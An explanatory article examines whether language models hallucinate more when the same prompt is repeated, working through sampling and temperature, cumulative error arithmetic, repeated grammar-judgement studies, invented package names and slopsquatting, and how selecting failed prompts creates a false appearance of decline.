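# Whether language models hallucinate more when the same prompt is repeated, and how to test it

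## What repeating a prompt means, and which error rate might rise

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece, and a hallucination is a plausible statement by such a model that is false or unsupported. At the start of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe giving DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, the same prompt three times. They asked for Kalai's birthday and told the model to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

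Some people who reissue prompts in this way report that the errors get worse. Their claim is that the more often a user issues the same prompt, the more likely the model is to hallucinate. The birthday case does not support this, since the third date is no more wrong than the first, but it does show that the claim has to be made more precise before anyone can test it. It could mean that the tenth answer is more likely to be false than the first. It could also mean that ten answers are more likely than one to contain a falsehood, which is a much weaker claim. Or it could concern only the answer that the user keeps. The same ambiguity affects claims about domain errors, meaning wrong answers to specialist questions in fields such as medicine, law, grammar or code, whether or not the model invented anything.

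### Why a model guesses

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the work in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace such answers to two stages in making a model. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Spelling and grammar recur constantly, so the model learns them well, but a birthday that appears once or never has no pattern to learn. They prove that, in a simplified setting, a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

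Later training is supposed to remove these errors. However, developers mostly compare models by accuracy, which gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model therefore has the higher accuracy, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

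A model that has learned a fact well will state it on nearly every attempt. If the model has to guess, its probability is spread over many possible answers, so repeated attempts give different ones. A user who asks for the same person's birthday three times and gets three different dates may think the model is getting worse, although the first date was also a guess.

### How a model produces one answer

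A model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Before adding each token it takes in the whole text so far, meaning the prompt plus whatever it has already written, and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, set out what happens next. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

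p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i and p_i is the probability of choosing it. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a customer-support system with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

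| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The software then generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.637 selects the order lookup, a number from 0.637 up to 0.839 selects escalation, and so on for the remaining options. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one, so a different token early on can change the rest of the answer. A complete answer produced this way is called a draw.

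At a temperature of zero the formula would require division by zero, so software usually takes the token with the highest score instead. This removes the randomness but doesn't correct errors. If the most likely tokens spell out a wrong date, the same wrong date comes back each time. We call a wrong answer a persistent error if it returns on most draws of a prompt, and a random error if it appears on some draws but not others. Lowering the temperature can suppress random errors, but it can also make a frequent wrong answer appear every time. Some current models don't allow this adjustment. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request that sets the temperature to a non-default value.

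### Why fresh draws do not get worse

If looking up the order is the only right action in the toy case, a draw at a temperature of 1 is wrong about 36% of the time. That rate doesn't depend on how often someone has issued the prompt before, because the formula contains only the temperature and the scores, and the scores depend on the text and the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training.

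The same holds for a whole answer. In Hydari and Iqbal's notation, an answer is a function of the weights, the text the model receives, the settings, the numerical environment in which the computation runs, and the state of the random number generator. If everything except the random numbers is fixed, they determine whether the answer is right or wrong, and it is wrong with some probability p. The tenth repetition uses new random numbers, but they come from the same distribution as those used the first time, and the function that turns them into an answer has not changed. The draws are therefore identically distributed, and the chance of error is p on every one.

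This argument assumes that answering a prompt doesn't change the model's weights and that the model receives the same text every time. The first assumption normally holds, because models learn during training and their weights stay fixed while they answer prompts. The second is standard for programs that call a model directly. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Conversation state* describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation with every request. If a program sends only the prompt, the model therefore sees none of its earlier answers.

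The error rate can rise with the repetition number (a draw's place in the sequence) only if something carries over from earlier draws or changes between draws.

### What could carry over or change

The most obvious way for one repeat to affect the next is through the conversation itself. When a user asks a question again below the first answer, the model's input is no longer the same, because it now includes the original question and the answer. Mistakes in earlier answers can then reappear in later ones. In *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first turn reappeared in later turns, depending on the model. Developers can also include earlier turns by using certain features. OpenAI has a setting that links a request to the previous response, and Anthropic has a trial feature that keeps the conversation on its servers.

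Opening a new chat does not guarantee a fresh context either, since a service may add custom instructions or remembered details from the user's account. Two people who type the same question may therefore send the model quite different texts. *An AI Odyssey, Part 2* (2026) describes two colleagues who asked their own ChatGPT accounts essentially the same question about OpenAI's software and received opposite answers. The author wonders whether the wording, the personal instructions or the conversation history made the difference. One case cannot show which of these mattered, and ordinary sampling alone could have produced the disagreement.

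Caches are a less likely cause. Some store finished answers. The code for the *Nature* paper, for example, saves responses to disk so that reruns reproduce the earlier results (see *Reproducing the experiments*). With such a cache, ten identical requests return the same answer ten times. This can make a model look more consistent than it is, but it cannot make the tenth answer worse than the first. Other caches store only intermediate calculations on text the model has already processed. These save time, but the model still has to generate the answer.

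Drift is a change in a service's answers over calendar time, for instance after the provider updates the model. Fortune (2023) reported on researchers who repeatedly asked GPT-4 whether 17077 is a prime number, which it is. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March 2023 to 2.4% in June, while that of GPT-3.5, an older model, rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Someone who asked either model this question every week that spring could have mistaken drift for an effect of repetition.

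Smaller changes can happen from one minute to the next. Hydari and Iqbal point out that providers process requests in batches, and that the other requests in a batch, or the route a request takes through the provider's machines, can slightly alter the token probabilities before any token is sampled. This adds variation, but there is no evident reason for it to trend in one direction as a user repeats the prompt.

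A repetition effect is a change in the error rate caused by someone having issued the prompt before. Unlike conversation history, drift and server conditions can change the error rate whether or not the person asking has used the prompt before. If the provider replaces the model between a user's fifth and sixth attempts, the sixth answer may be worse, but it would have been equally worse for someone asking for the first time that day. Comparing repeat and first-time users at the same moment would distinguish a repetition effect from these other changes. A single user's log is not enough, because the repetition number and the date always rise together.

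### Three error rates

The per-answer error rate, written p above, is the chance that a single draw is wrong. The strong form of the claim is about this rate.

The cumulative error probability is the chance that at least one of k draws is wrong. If the draws are independent and each is wrong with probability p, all k are right with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 5%, the chance of at least one error rises from 5% in one draw to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, in ten, even though later draws are no more likely to be wrong than the first.

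| Per-answer error rate | 1 draw | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

This arithmetic can easily feel like decline to the user. With p at 5% and ten draws, about 35 in 100 users will get a right answer first and at least one wrong answer later, while only about 5 in 100 will get a wrong answer first and a right one later. Stories of a good start followed by a hallucination should therefore outnumber stories of recovery by seven to one, even though the error rate hasn't changed. A user who repeats the prompt until an answer is wrong, and then stops, will also always end on a wrong answer. Comparing only the first and tenth draws removes the imbalance, because right then wrong and wrong then right each have a probability of 4.75%.

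The formula assumes that the draws are independent. If a program reuses the same random seed under matched conditions, or a cache returns a stored answer, ten draws amount to one and the cumulative probability stays at p. The formula also applies to one prompt at a time, and prompts differ in difficulty. Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, had ChatGPT judge 719 hypotheses from business research as true or false, ten times each. About 20% of the answers were wrong. If every hypothesis had carried that 20% risk, around 89% of them would have drawn at least one wrong answer in ten, but only 27.1% did. The errors were concentrated, with 13.9% of the hypotheses drawing a wrong answer all ten times. Using an average error rate in the formula can therefore greatly overstate how many questions will draw at least one wrong answer.

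In practice, the error rate of the answer finally used often matters more than either of these quantities. It depends on how the user, or a program, chooses among the draws. Someone who always keeps the latest answer has an error rate of p, the same as asking once. If the draws are independent, someone who can always recognise a right answer goes wrong only when all k draws are wrong, which has probability p^k. Someone who always picks a wrong answer when there is one goes wrong with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Every other method, including taking a vote, falls between these limits. With a p of 5% and ten draws, the limits are practically zero and 40%, so choosing among ten answers can be much more or much less reliable than using a single answer. There is far less to gain when the model has never learned the fact. Ten blind guesses at a birthday include the right date less than 3% of the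 time, so even a perfect method of choosing would fail more than 97% of the time.

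## Grammar questions asked ten times: two direct tests of repetition

A direct test for a repetition effect is to ask a model many questions several times each, number the answers to each question in order, and check whether later answers are wrong more often. Dentella, Günther and Leivada have done this twice with questions about English grammar. They mainly wanted to know whether language models judge sentences as people do, but they also tested whether a model improves when a prompt is repeated, and the same analysis would reveal a decline. A wrong judgement in these tests is a domain error. The model answers yes or no, so it has little opportunity to invent anything.

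### The first study

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (2023), Dentella, Günther and Leivada tested three OpenAI models between November 2022 and February 2023. Two were versions of GPT-3, text-davinci-002 (davinci2) and text-davinci-003 (davinci3). The third was ChatGPT, which then ran on a GPT-3.5 series model.

The team used 80 sentences, ten for each of eight grammatical phenomena, and half broke a rule. In one group, clauses sit inside other clauses and the faulty sentences lack a verb. In another, adverbs are in the wrong order. The team asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for every sentence. They shuffled the prompts, so repeats of a sentence were scattered among questions about other sentences. This gave 800 judgements per model and 2,400 in total.

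The models were right 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They answered yes to 74.7% of the questions, although only half of the sentences were grammatical, and davinci3 answered yes to 89.1%. If a model says yes more often as a question is repeated, its accuracy rises on grammatical sentences and falls on ungrammatical ones, even if it has become no better or worse at telling them apart.

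### How the statistical model works

Some sentences are much harder than others, and ten answers about one sentence do not carry as much information as ten answers about ten sentences. Dentella and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects logistic model, a regression for right-or-wrong outcomes that gives each sentence its own difficulty. In its simplest form it is

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b·r + u_s

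Here q is the chance of a right answer and r is the repetition number. The term u_s, called a random intercept, shifts the line up for an easy sentence and down for a hard one. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps q between 0 and 1. Accuracy falls with repetition if b is negative and stays the same if b is zero. With b at −0.05, for example, each further presentation multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 0.95. If the model judges a sentence correctly 50% of the time at first, it would do so about 39% of the time by the tenth presentation.

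The team tested a term by fitting the statistical model with and without it and comparing how well the two versions matched the data. A large chi-square value from this comparison means the term improves the fit. They also added interactions, which let the slope b differ between language models, or between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

### What happened to accuracy

Repetition number made no difference overall (chi-square 0.00, p = 0.992). Given how much the answers varied, 2,400 judgements should have been enough to detect an average fall of about six percentage points between the first presentation and the tenth, if the answers were independent. These results therefore do not support the strong claim about repetition as a general rule for these models.

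However, the average combines slopes that differed between the three models (p = 0.001), and the difference depended on whether the sentence was grammatical (p < 0.001). Davinci2's accuracy declined on both kinds of sentence, more clearly on the grammatical ones. Davinci3's accuracy rose on grammatical sentences and fell by the same amount on ungrammatical ones, which Dentella and colleagues interpret as a growing tendency to say yes. ChatGPT seemed to improve on ungrammatical sentences. In a footnote, Dentella and colleagues check the overall results with d′, a measure that accounts for both correct and mistaken yes answers, but they do not apply it to the trends.

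Only davinci2's pattern resembles what users describe. A simple drift towards yes or no can't explain it, since that would have improved the model's answers on one half of the sentences.

The article's combined analysis of people and language models is weaker evidence of decline than it appears. The team also gave the sentences to 80 people, ten repeats each, and fitted one statistical model to all the answers. They report that the language models' accuracy on ungrammatical sentences decreases with repetition (b = −0.05, p = 0.010). But this coefficient is the difference between the slopes for ungrammatical and grammatical sentences, which can be negative even when accuracy rises on both. It is also a single estimate for people and language models together, and people supplied 8,000 of the 10,400 judgements. In the analysis of the language models alone, the corresponding term was far from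 significant (p = 0.849).

The human answers also show that the method can detect a trend across repetitions. People became more accurate and changed their answers less often as they saw the same sentences again. This is expected, because people can remember their earlier answers.

### Oscillation and deviation

Dentella and colleagues also measure in two ways how much a model's answers to the same sentence vary. An oscillation is a change from one answer to the next, so ten answers can contain up to nine. Deviations count how often the model gave its less frequent answer, which is at most five times in ten. The paper illustrates the difference with four invented sequences, in which Y is yes and N is no.

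| Ten answers to one sentence | Oscillations | Deviations |
|---|---|---|
| YYYYYYYYYN | 1 | 1 |
| YYYYNYYYYY | 2 | 1 |
| YYYYYNNNNN | 1 | 5 |
| YNYNYNYNYN | 9 | 5 |

Neither measure shows whether the answers are improving. In the third row, the model switches from right to wrong halfway through if the sentence is grammatical, and from wrong to right if it is ungrammatical, but the scores are the same either way.

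Together, though, the two measures can show whether order matters. Five yeses and five noes can be arranged in 252 orders, with an average of five oscillations. Only two of those orders have a single oscillation, so independent draws with an even split would produce a sequence like the third row less than 1% of the time. The fourth row is equally unlikely. So a user who sees five good answers followed by five bad ones has some reason to suspect that something changed, but chance alone would usually scatter the five bad answers among the ten.

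The three models gave 1.84 deviating answers per sentence on average, and the chance of an oscillation was about 22%. Dentella and colleagues found no sign that oscillations became more or less frequent with repetition. The instability was not the main source of the errors. When the team kept only the more frequent answer to each sentence, the share of yes answers rose from 74.7% to 85.0%, and accuracy on ungrammatical sentences fell. Many of the errors were persistent, and a change of answer sometimes corrected them.

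### The second study

Dentella, Günther and Leivada followed up with *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (2025), which tests whether larger models do better. They kept four of the eight phenomena, chosen because the earlier models had done poorly on them, and again presented each of the 40 sentences ten times. In September 2023 they tested Google's Bard and ChatGPT-4, and compared both with the ChatGPT answers from February, now labelled ChatGPT-3.5. So 800 of the 1,200 judgements analysed were new.

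ChatGPT-4 was right 80.3% of the time, slightly more often than people (76.1%). Adding repetition number improved the statistical model (p = 0.027), and letting its effect vary by language model and type of sentence improved it further (p < 0.001). The effects of repetition again went in different directions.

| Study and model | Grammatical sentences | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, davinci2 | Fell | Fell, less clearly |
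| 2023, davinci3 | Rose | Fell |
| 2023, ChatGPT | No improvement | Rose |
| 2025, ChatGPT-3.5 (half of the same data) | Fell | Fell |
| 2025, Bard | Fell | Rose |
| 2025, ChatGPT-4 | Rose | No significant change |

In the discussion section of their 2025 article, Dentella and colleagues write that Bard's answers on grammatical sentences tend to become accurate with repetition. This is probably a slip, because their results and summary table show Bard's accuracy falling on grammatical sentences and rising on ungrammatical ones.

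They also write that ChatGPT-4 gets worse on ungrammatical sentences, but the coefficient they report, −0.04 (p = 0.514), is not good evidence of a decline. The wording appears to have survived from an earlier version, since Dentella, Günther and Leivada's 2024 preprint of *Language in vivo vs. in silico* already describes a slight decrease and gives no separate test of it. The figures don't show that accuracy is constant either, because they imply a 95% range for the slope of roughly −0.16 to 0.08. If ChatGPT-4 judged a sentence correctly two times out of three at the first presentation, a slope in that range could put its accuracy at the tenth anywhere from about a third to about four fifths.

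### The same answers, two directions

The two rows for ChatGPT in the table come from the same set of answers. Its accuracy on ungrammatical sentences seemed to rise with repetition across all eight phenomena combined, but it fell across four of them. Accuracy on the other four must therefore have risen by enough to outweigh the fall. Repetition would have to make ChatGPT better at detecting, say, a wrong order of adverbs and worse at detecting a missing verb.

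There is no obvious reason why it should. More likely, the trend varies from sentence to sentence, and the average depends on which sentences are in the set. If so, neither direction is much help in predicting what would happen with a new set of sentences, let alone with questions about medicine or law.

The statistical model does not allow for this. The formulas in the 2025 article include random intercepts for sentences and phenomena, so some sentences can be harder than others, but every sentence of a given type shares one slope for a given language model. A random slope would replace b with b + v_s, where v_s is how far sentence s departs from the average trend. When trends differ between sentences and the statistical model leaves this out, a few sentences with strong trends count as evidence about all sentences, and the p-values come out too small.

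ChatGPT-4's improvement on grammatical sentences shows that a statistically significant trend can depend on very few wrong answers. The reported slope is 0.376 per presentation (p = 0.005), which would multiply the odds of a right answer by about 30 between the first presentation and the tenth. But ChatGPT-4 was right in 93.5% of the 200 judgements on these sentences, so the trend depends entirely on when the 13 wrong answers occurred. Two sentences that it rejected on the first six presentations and accepted afterwards would account for 12 of them.

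The number of tests is a smaller problem. In the first study alone, the team tested repetition number in four ways for accuracy and four ways for oscillations, before making any comparison with people. With that many tests, a p-value of 0.027 or 0.010 is not very surprising even if there is no real effect. The strongest interactions have p-values of 0.001 or less and would remain significant after correcting for a few dozen tests. But they could still result from the missing random slopes, which that correction would not fix.

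### Did the prompts share a conversation?

How to interpret the trends depends on whether each prompt opened a new chat. If the prompts followed one another in a single chat, the studies measured the influence of a long conversation. Neither article's main text specifies which setup was used. Dentella and colleagues state that they used the models' commercial interfaces with default settings for the second study, but this is compatible with either setup.

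Some of their suggested explanations would make sense only if earlier answers remained in the model's context. They consider whether a model might correct its initial mistakes as a question is repeated, and speculate that models might have a built-in strategy of switching answers when they get the same question again.

The averages for ChatGPT-4 give a weak hint that its answers did not come in random order. Its oscillation rate of 12.5% amounts to 45 changes of answer over the 40 sentences, and its average of 1.03 deviations per sentence amounts to 41 less frequent answers. In random order, those answers would be expected to produce between 41 and 74 changes, with 41 applying only if every unstable sentence split five to five. The observed 45 is close to the bottom of that range. ChatGPT-4 may have split almost evenly on about ten sentences and been steady on the rest, which would be consistent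 with random order. Otherwise, identical answers tended to come in runs, which could happen if the model could see its earlier answers or if its accuracy changed during the test. The team has posted its data online, and the order of the answers to each sentence would help to decide between these explanations.

Even separate chats would not rule out drift during the test. In a shuffled list of 800 prompts, a sentence first appears at about position 73 on average and for the tenth time at about position 728. To separate drift from repetition, the team would have needed to introduce some sentences late in the test.

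### Criticism of the first study

The published dispute about the 2023 article mostly concerns whether language models know grammar. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues object to its task, prompt wording and labels. They do not examine repetition number, but two of their points affect how to interpret a trend in accuracy across repetitions.

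People in the original study had to press one of two keys, C for correct or N for not correct, while the language models could answer freely. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instruction as people, the bias towards answering yes disappeared in all of them except davinci2, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people. Since changing the wording can remove this bias, davinci3's opposite trends may also depend on the wording of the question.

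They also argue that some of the "errors" are debatable. One sentence labelled ungrammatical describes a foreman who "presumably saved themselves" after a cave-in, which is acceptable to speakers who use "themselves" for one person. In the original data, 43% of participants accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which is also labelled ungrammatical. When a model accepts such a sentence more often over time, its score falls, although many English speakers would accept it too. The foreman sentence is also among the 40 in the second study.

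In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella maintain that the models' answers were unstable, but they do not discuss trends. They also find a weakness in the new test. Hu and colleagues scored one model's reply, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", as correct because it ends in C. A scoring rule like this could create a trend or hide one if such replies became more common during a test.

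### Later tests and newer models

In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023), Dentella, Günther and colleagues, the same group with two more co-authors, gave seven models 40 simple comprehension questions, such as whether Mary deceived Lucy if Lucy was deceived by Mary. They asked each question three times allowing free-form answers and three times requesting a single word. All three answers agreed on 66% of questions for Bard, the lowest share, and 83% for Falcon, an open model with the highest. They did not analyze the results by repetition number.

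That project also mixed the effect of repetition with the effect of a changed instruction. The models were more accurate when asked for one word, but the one-word questions always came second, after each model had already received every question three times. The instruction is the more likely reason for the difference, and the scoring of one-word answers was also lenient. But because the order never changed, the comparison can't rule out that repetition contributed.

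Recent work in the grammar debate tests newer models. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, for example, compares human ratings of difficult sentences with GPT-4o's ratings and includes answers from GPT-5.1. No newer version of the ten-presentation test appears to use repetition number as a predictor. The two existing tests used models from 2022 and 2023, and davinci2, which showed the clearest decline, is no longer available for retesting.

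## Invented package names when the same coding prompt is run ten times

A model has more room to invent things when asked for code than when asked a yes-or-no question about grammar. Programmers rarely write all their own code. They install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models that write code often name packages to install, and sometimes they name one that doesn't exist, which researchers call a package hallucination. These are easier to check than most false statements because a program can look up the name in the registry.

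Recurring invented names are a security risk because almost anyone can publish a package. If a model keeps recommending the same nonexistent name, an attacker can publish harmful code under it and wait for people to install it, which is known as slopsquatting. A name that never recurs is of little use to an attacker, so security researchers had a practical reason to run the same prompts many times. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found that only about 1% of 2,282 invented names had been registered within roughly six months, at least one of them with malware.

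### How often models invent packages

For *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. All 16 wrote Python, and 14 also wrote JavaScript. About half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. A language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

To collect package names, the team then searched each response for installation commands, asked the model which packages its code needed, and asked it separately which packages would help with the original task. They counted any name missing from the registries' January 2024 lists as invented.

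The models produced 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% did not exist. The average was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open-source ones. Individual results ranged from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo in Python to 35.71% for CodeLlama 7B, a small open model, in JavaScript. These percentages are shares of package names, and they differ from the per-answer error rate because an answer that names ten packages has ten chances to include an invented one.

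The 2024 rates are out of date. In April 2026 Churilov sent the same prompts to five newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. Depending on the model, 3.63% to 5.02% of the package names did not exist, and 2.15% to 3.39% of the answers contained at least one such name. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, did about as well as the others. The comparison with 2024 is approximate, because Churilov took the names from the code and installation commands, whereas Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models to list them.

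All five models invented the same 104 names. These make up less than 5% of the different names in Churilov's data but 42% of all mentions of nonexistent packages. The errors may not be random, since Churilov suggests that the models learned some of these names from shared training text that refers to packages informally, and formed others by extending a naming convention too far.

These figures come from the November 2026 revision of Churilov's paper. Earlier versions gave 4.62% to 6.10% and 127 shared names. Those versions used outdated registry lists and counted some correct code as wrong, because a Python package can be imported under a different name from the one used to install it.

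### Ten reruns of prompts that had already failed

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 Python prompts that had each produced an invented package name and ran each prompt ten more times, using four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B). For each prompt, they counted how often the original invented name came back. They report that 39% of the names never returned and 58% returned more than once, including 43% that returned every time. By subtraction, 3% returned exactly once and 15% returned more than once but not every time.

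| Times the name returned in ten reruns | Share of names |
|---|---|
| Never | 39% |
| Once | 3% |
| Two to nine times | 15% |
| Ten times | 43% |

If every invented name had a 50% chance of recurring on each rerun, only about one in a thousand would recur all ten times, and about the same share would never recur. The names must therefore have differed greatly in how likely they were to recur, with many being persistent errors and many others random.

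The 43% is a share of invented names that had already appeared once, so it doesn't mean that 43% of coding prompts always produce an invented package. Shorter accounts make this easy to miss. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025), an article for a wider audience, rounds the figure to 45% and doesn't explain how the prompts were chosen. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Hallucinations Create “Slopsquatting” Supply Chain Threat* repeats the 43% and the 39% and doesn't explain the choice of prompts either.

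The test also can't show whether errors become more likely with repetition. The team reports how many times each name returned but not on which reruns, so a name that appeared only in the first five is counted the same as one that appeared only in the last five. They also tracked only the original name. When it did not return, the model may have invented a different one, so some of the 39% may come from prompts that produced an invented name every time. Ten reruns can also miss a name that recurs occasionally. A name with a 20% chance of returning on each rerun would be absent from all ten about 11% of the time.

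The temperature may have exaggerated the split between "always" and "never". In the main test, the open models wrote code at a temperature of 0.7 but listed packages at 0.01, which removes nearly all randomness. The paper gives no separate settings for the reruns. If they were the same, a model asked directly for useful packages would give the same names almost every time, while names that depended on freshly written code would be more likely to change.

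Some of the recurring names may not have been errors. Python's standard library includes modules, such as json, that don't need to be installed from a registry. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight small open models and showed that counting these modules as invented can inflate a Python hallucination rate by up to 9.4 percentage points. A model that rightly lists json will probably do so on every rerun, so the scoring mistake would look like a persistent error. It is unclear how much this affected the 43%. Churilov checked for the same mistake in the 2026 data and found no cases.

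An earlier test found much less recurrence. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado chose 20 questions that had produced an invented package on the first try and put each to four models 100 times. Lanyado reports "repetitiveness" of 13.6% for GPT-3.5, 14% for Gemini, 19.6% for GPT-4 and 24.2% for a model from Cohere, but does not define the measure precisely. Lanyado also instructed the models to say when they did not know the answer, which may have made invented names recur less often. With only 20 questions, chance could also explain part of the difference from the later study.

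Nobody appears to have repeated the ten-run test on current commercial models. Churilov drew one answer per prompt, so the 2026 data can't show whether the same model would invent the same name again. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) extends the research on invented packages to Rust.

### How selection creates a false increase

Choosing prompts because they have already failed can make repetition look harmful when it has no effect. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 prompts wrong 90% of the time and the other 900 wrong 2% of the time, however often anyone repeats them. One run of all 1,000 produces about 90 errors on the hard prompts and 18 on the easy ones, or 108 in total, an error rate of 10.8%.

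Rerunning only the 108 prompts that failed produces an average of 81 errors from the 90 hard prompts and 0.36 from the 18 easy ones, an error rate of 81.36 / 108, or about 75%. This is about seven times the original 10.8% because hard prompts make up five sixths of the rerun but only a tenth of the full set. No prompt became harder, so the increase does not show that repetition made errors more likely.

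The same data also don't show that repetition helps. The error rate on the 108 prompts fell from 100% to 75%, but only prompts that failed on the first run were included. The 892 prompts that succeeded on the first run would fail about 3% of the time on a rerun, adding roughly 27 errors to the 81 from the first group. Rerunning all 1,000 would therefore produce about 108 errors again.

Users can make this selection without meaning to, since someone who gets a good answer has little reason to ask again. If every user in the example repeats a prompt until the answer is right, a log of their attempts will look like this:

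| Attempt | Prompts issued | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 108 | 10.8% |
| Second | 108 | 81 | 75% |
| Third | 81 | 73 | 90% |
| Fourth | 73 | 66 | 90% |

The error rate in the log rises the more often a user issues a prompt, entirely because the easy prompts drop out. This rise matches the complaint. By the third attempt, almost all remaining prompts are hard, and the error rate levels off at 90%.

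The size of the false increase depends on how much the prompts differ. A prompt with error rate p has a chance p of failing the first time and entering the rerun, and then a chance p of failing again. The error rate in the rerun is therefore the average of p² divided by the average of p, which in the example is 0.0814 / 0.108. The same result can be written as

error rate after a first error = m + ρ(1 − m)

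Here m is the average error rate and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in correctness that comes from differences between prompts rather than between draws of the same prompt. In the example ρ is about 0.72, so the formula gives 0.108 + 0.72 × 0.892, or about 75%. If all prompts were equally difficult, ρ would be 0 and the rerun would have the same error rate as the first run. If each prompt always produced a correct answer or always produced a wrong one, ρ would be 1 and every prompt in the rerun would fail.

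This also affects how to interpret the 43% that Spracklen and colleagues found. A prompt that fails 90% of the time is 45 times as likely to fail in the first run, and so be eligible for the reruns, as one that fails 2% of the time. The sample therefore contains a higher proportion of persistent errors than a list of everything the models might ever invent. It fairly represents the prompts that failed on a single run, which is closer to what an ordinary user encounters.

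### Why ten draws affect fewer prompts than the average suggests

The chance of at least one error over repeated runs also depends on how much prompts differ in difficulty. If every prompt had the average error rate of 10.8%, the chance of at least one error in ten independent runs would be 1 − 0.892^10, or 68%.

In the example, a hard prompt is practically certain to fail at least once in ten draws. An easy prompt has a 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%, chance of failing at least once. For a prompt picked at random, the chance is therefore 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 18%, or about 26%.

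In both cases, running each of the 1,000 prompts ten times gives 10,000 answers, of which about 1,080 are wrong. If all the prompts were equally difficult, these errors would affect about 680 prompts. In the example they affect only about 265, because 900 of the errors fall on the 100 hard prompts, and repeated errors on the same prompt don't increase the number of prompts affected.

For this reason, if prompts differ in difficulty and the draws of each prompt are independent, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the share of prompts that will fail at least once. ChatGPT's answers to the business hypotheses that Cicek and colleagues gave it showed the same pattern.

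An individual user's chance of seeing an error depends on the prompt and is neither 26% nor 68%. With an easy prompt, the chance of seeing at least one error rises from 2% in one draw to 18% in ten. With a hard prompt, it is already 90% on the first draw, so more draws add little.

### How much coding prompts differ

The proportions in the example are invented, but real coding prompts differ widely. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 requests that no program could satisfy. Some named a package that doesn't exist, and others asked for something mathematically impossible, such as using a fixed amount of memory to count exactly how many different items appear in a stream. A good answer would point out the problem or, for a misspelled package name, supply the right one. In 54% of cases, the model went along with the request or invented something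 else.

Which prompt a model received explained 34% of the variance in the outcomes, and which model answered explained 15%. Ten of the 270 prompts misled none of the 17 models, and 33 misled at least 16. If all the prompts had been equally difficult and the models had erred independently, fewer than one prompt would have been expected to mislead at least 16 models.

Models made the most errors on requests that looked ordinary. They accepted nonexistent npm packages with plausible names 94% of the time, but accepted misspelled names of real packages only 14% of the time. The wording also seemed to affect the error rate, which was 64% for requests presented as examples for internal documentation and 43% for those from someone learning the language. Each request appeared with only one wording, so part of this gap may come from the tasks themselves. Still, a user who rewords a prompt when repeating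 it may make it easier or harder, and should not treat the result as another sample from the same prompt.

The 34% measures how far different models fail on the same requests. It is not an intraclass correlation for repeated draws, because Dasu and colleagues took one answer per prompt from each model, nearly always at a temperature of zero. It leaves out variation from prompts that are hard for one model and easy for another, so differences between prompts could explain much more of the variance for a user who keeps returning to one model. The error rates above don't apply to everyday coding, because they come from requests designed to provoke hallucinations. On 91 similar requests that did have a solution, the models hallucinated only 5% of the time.

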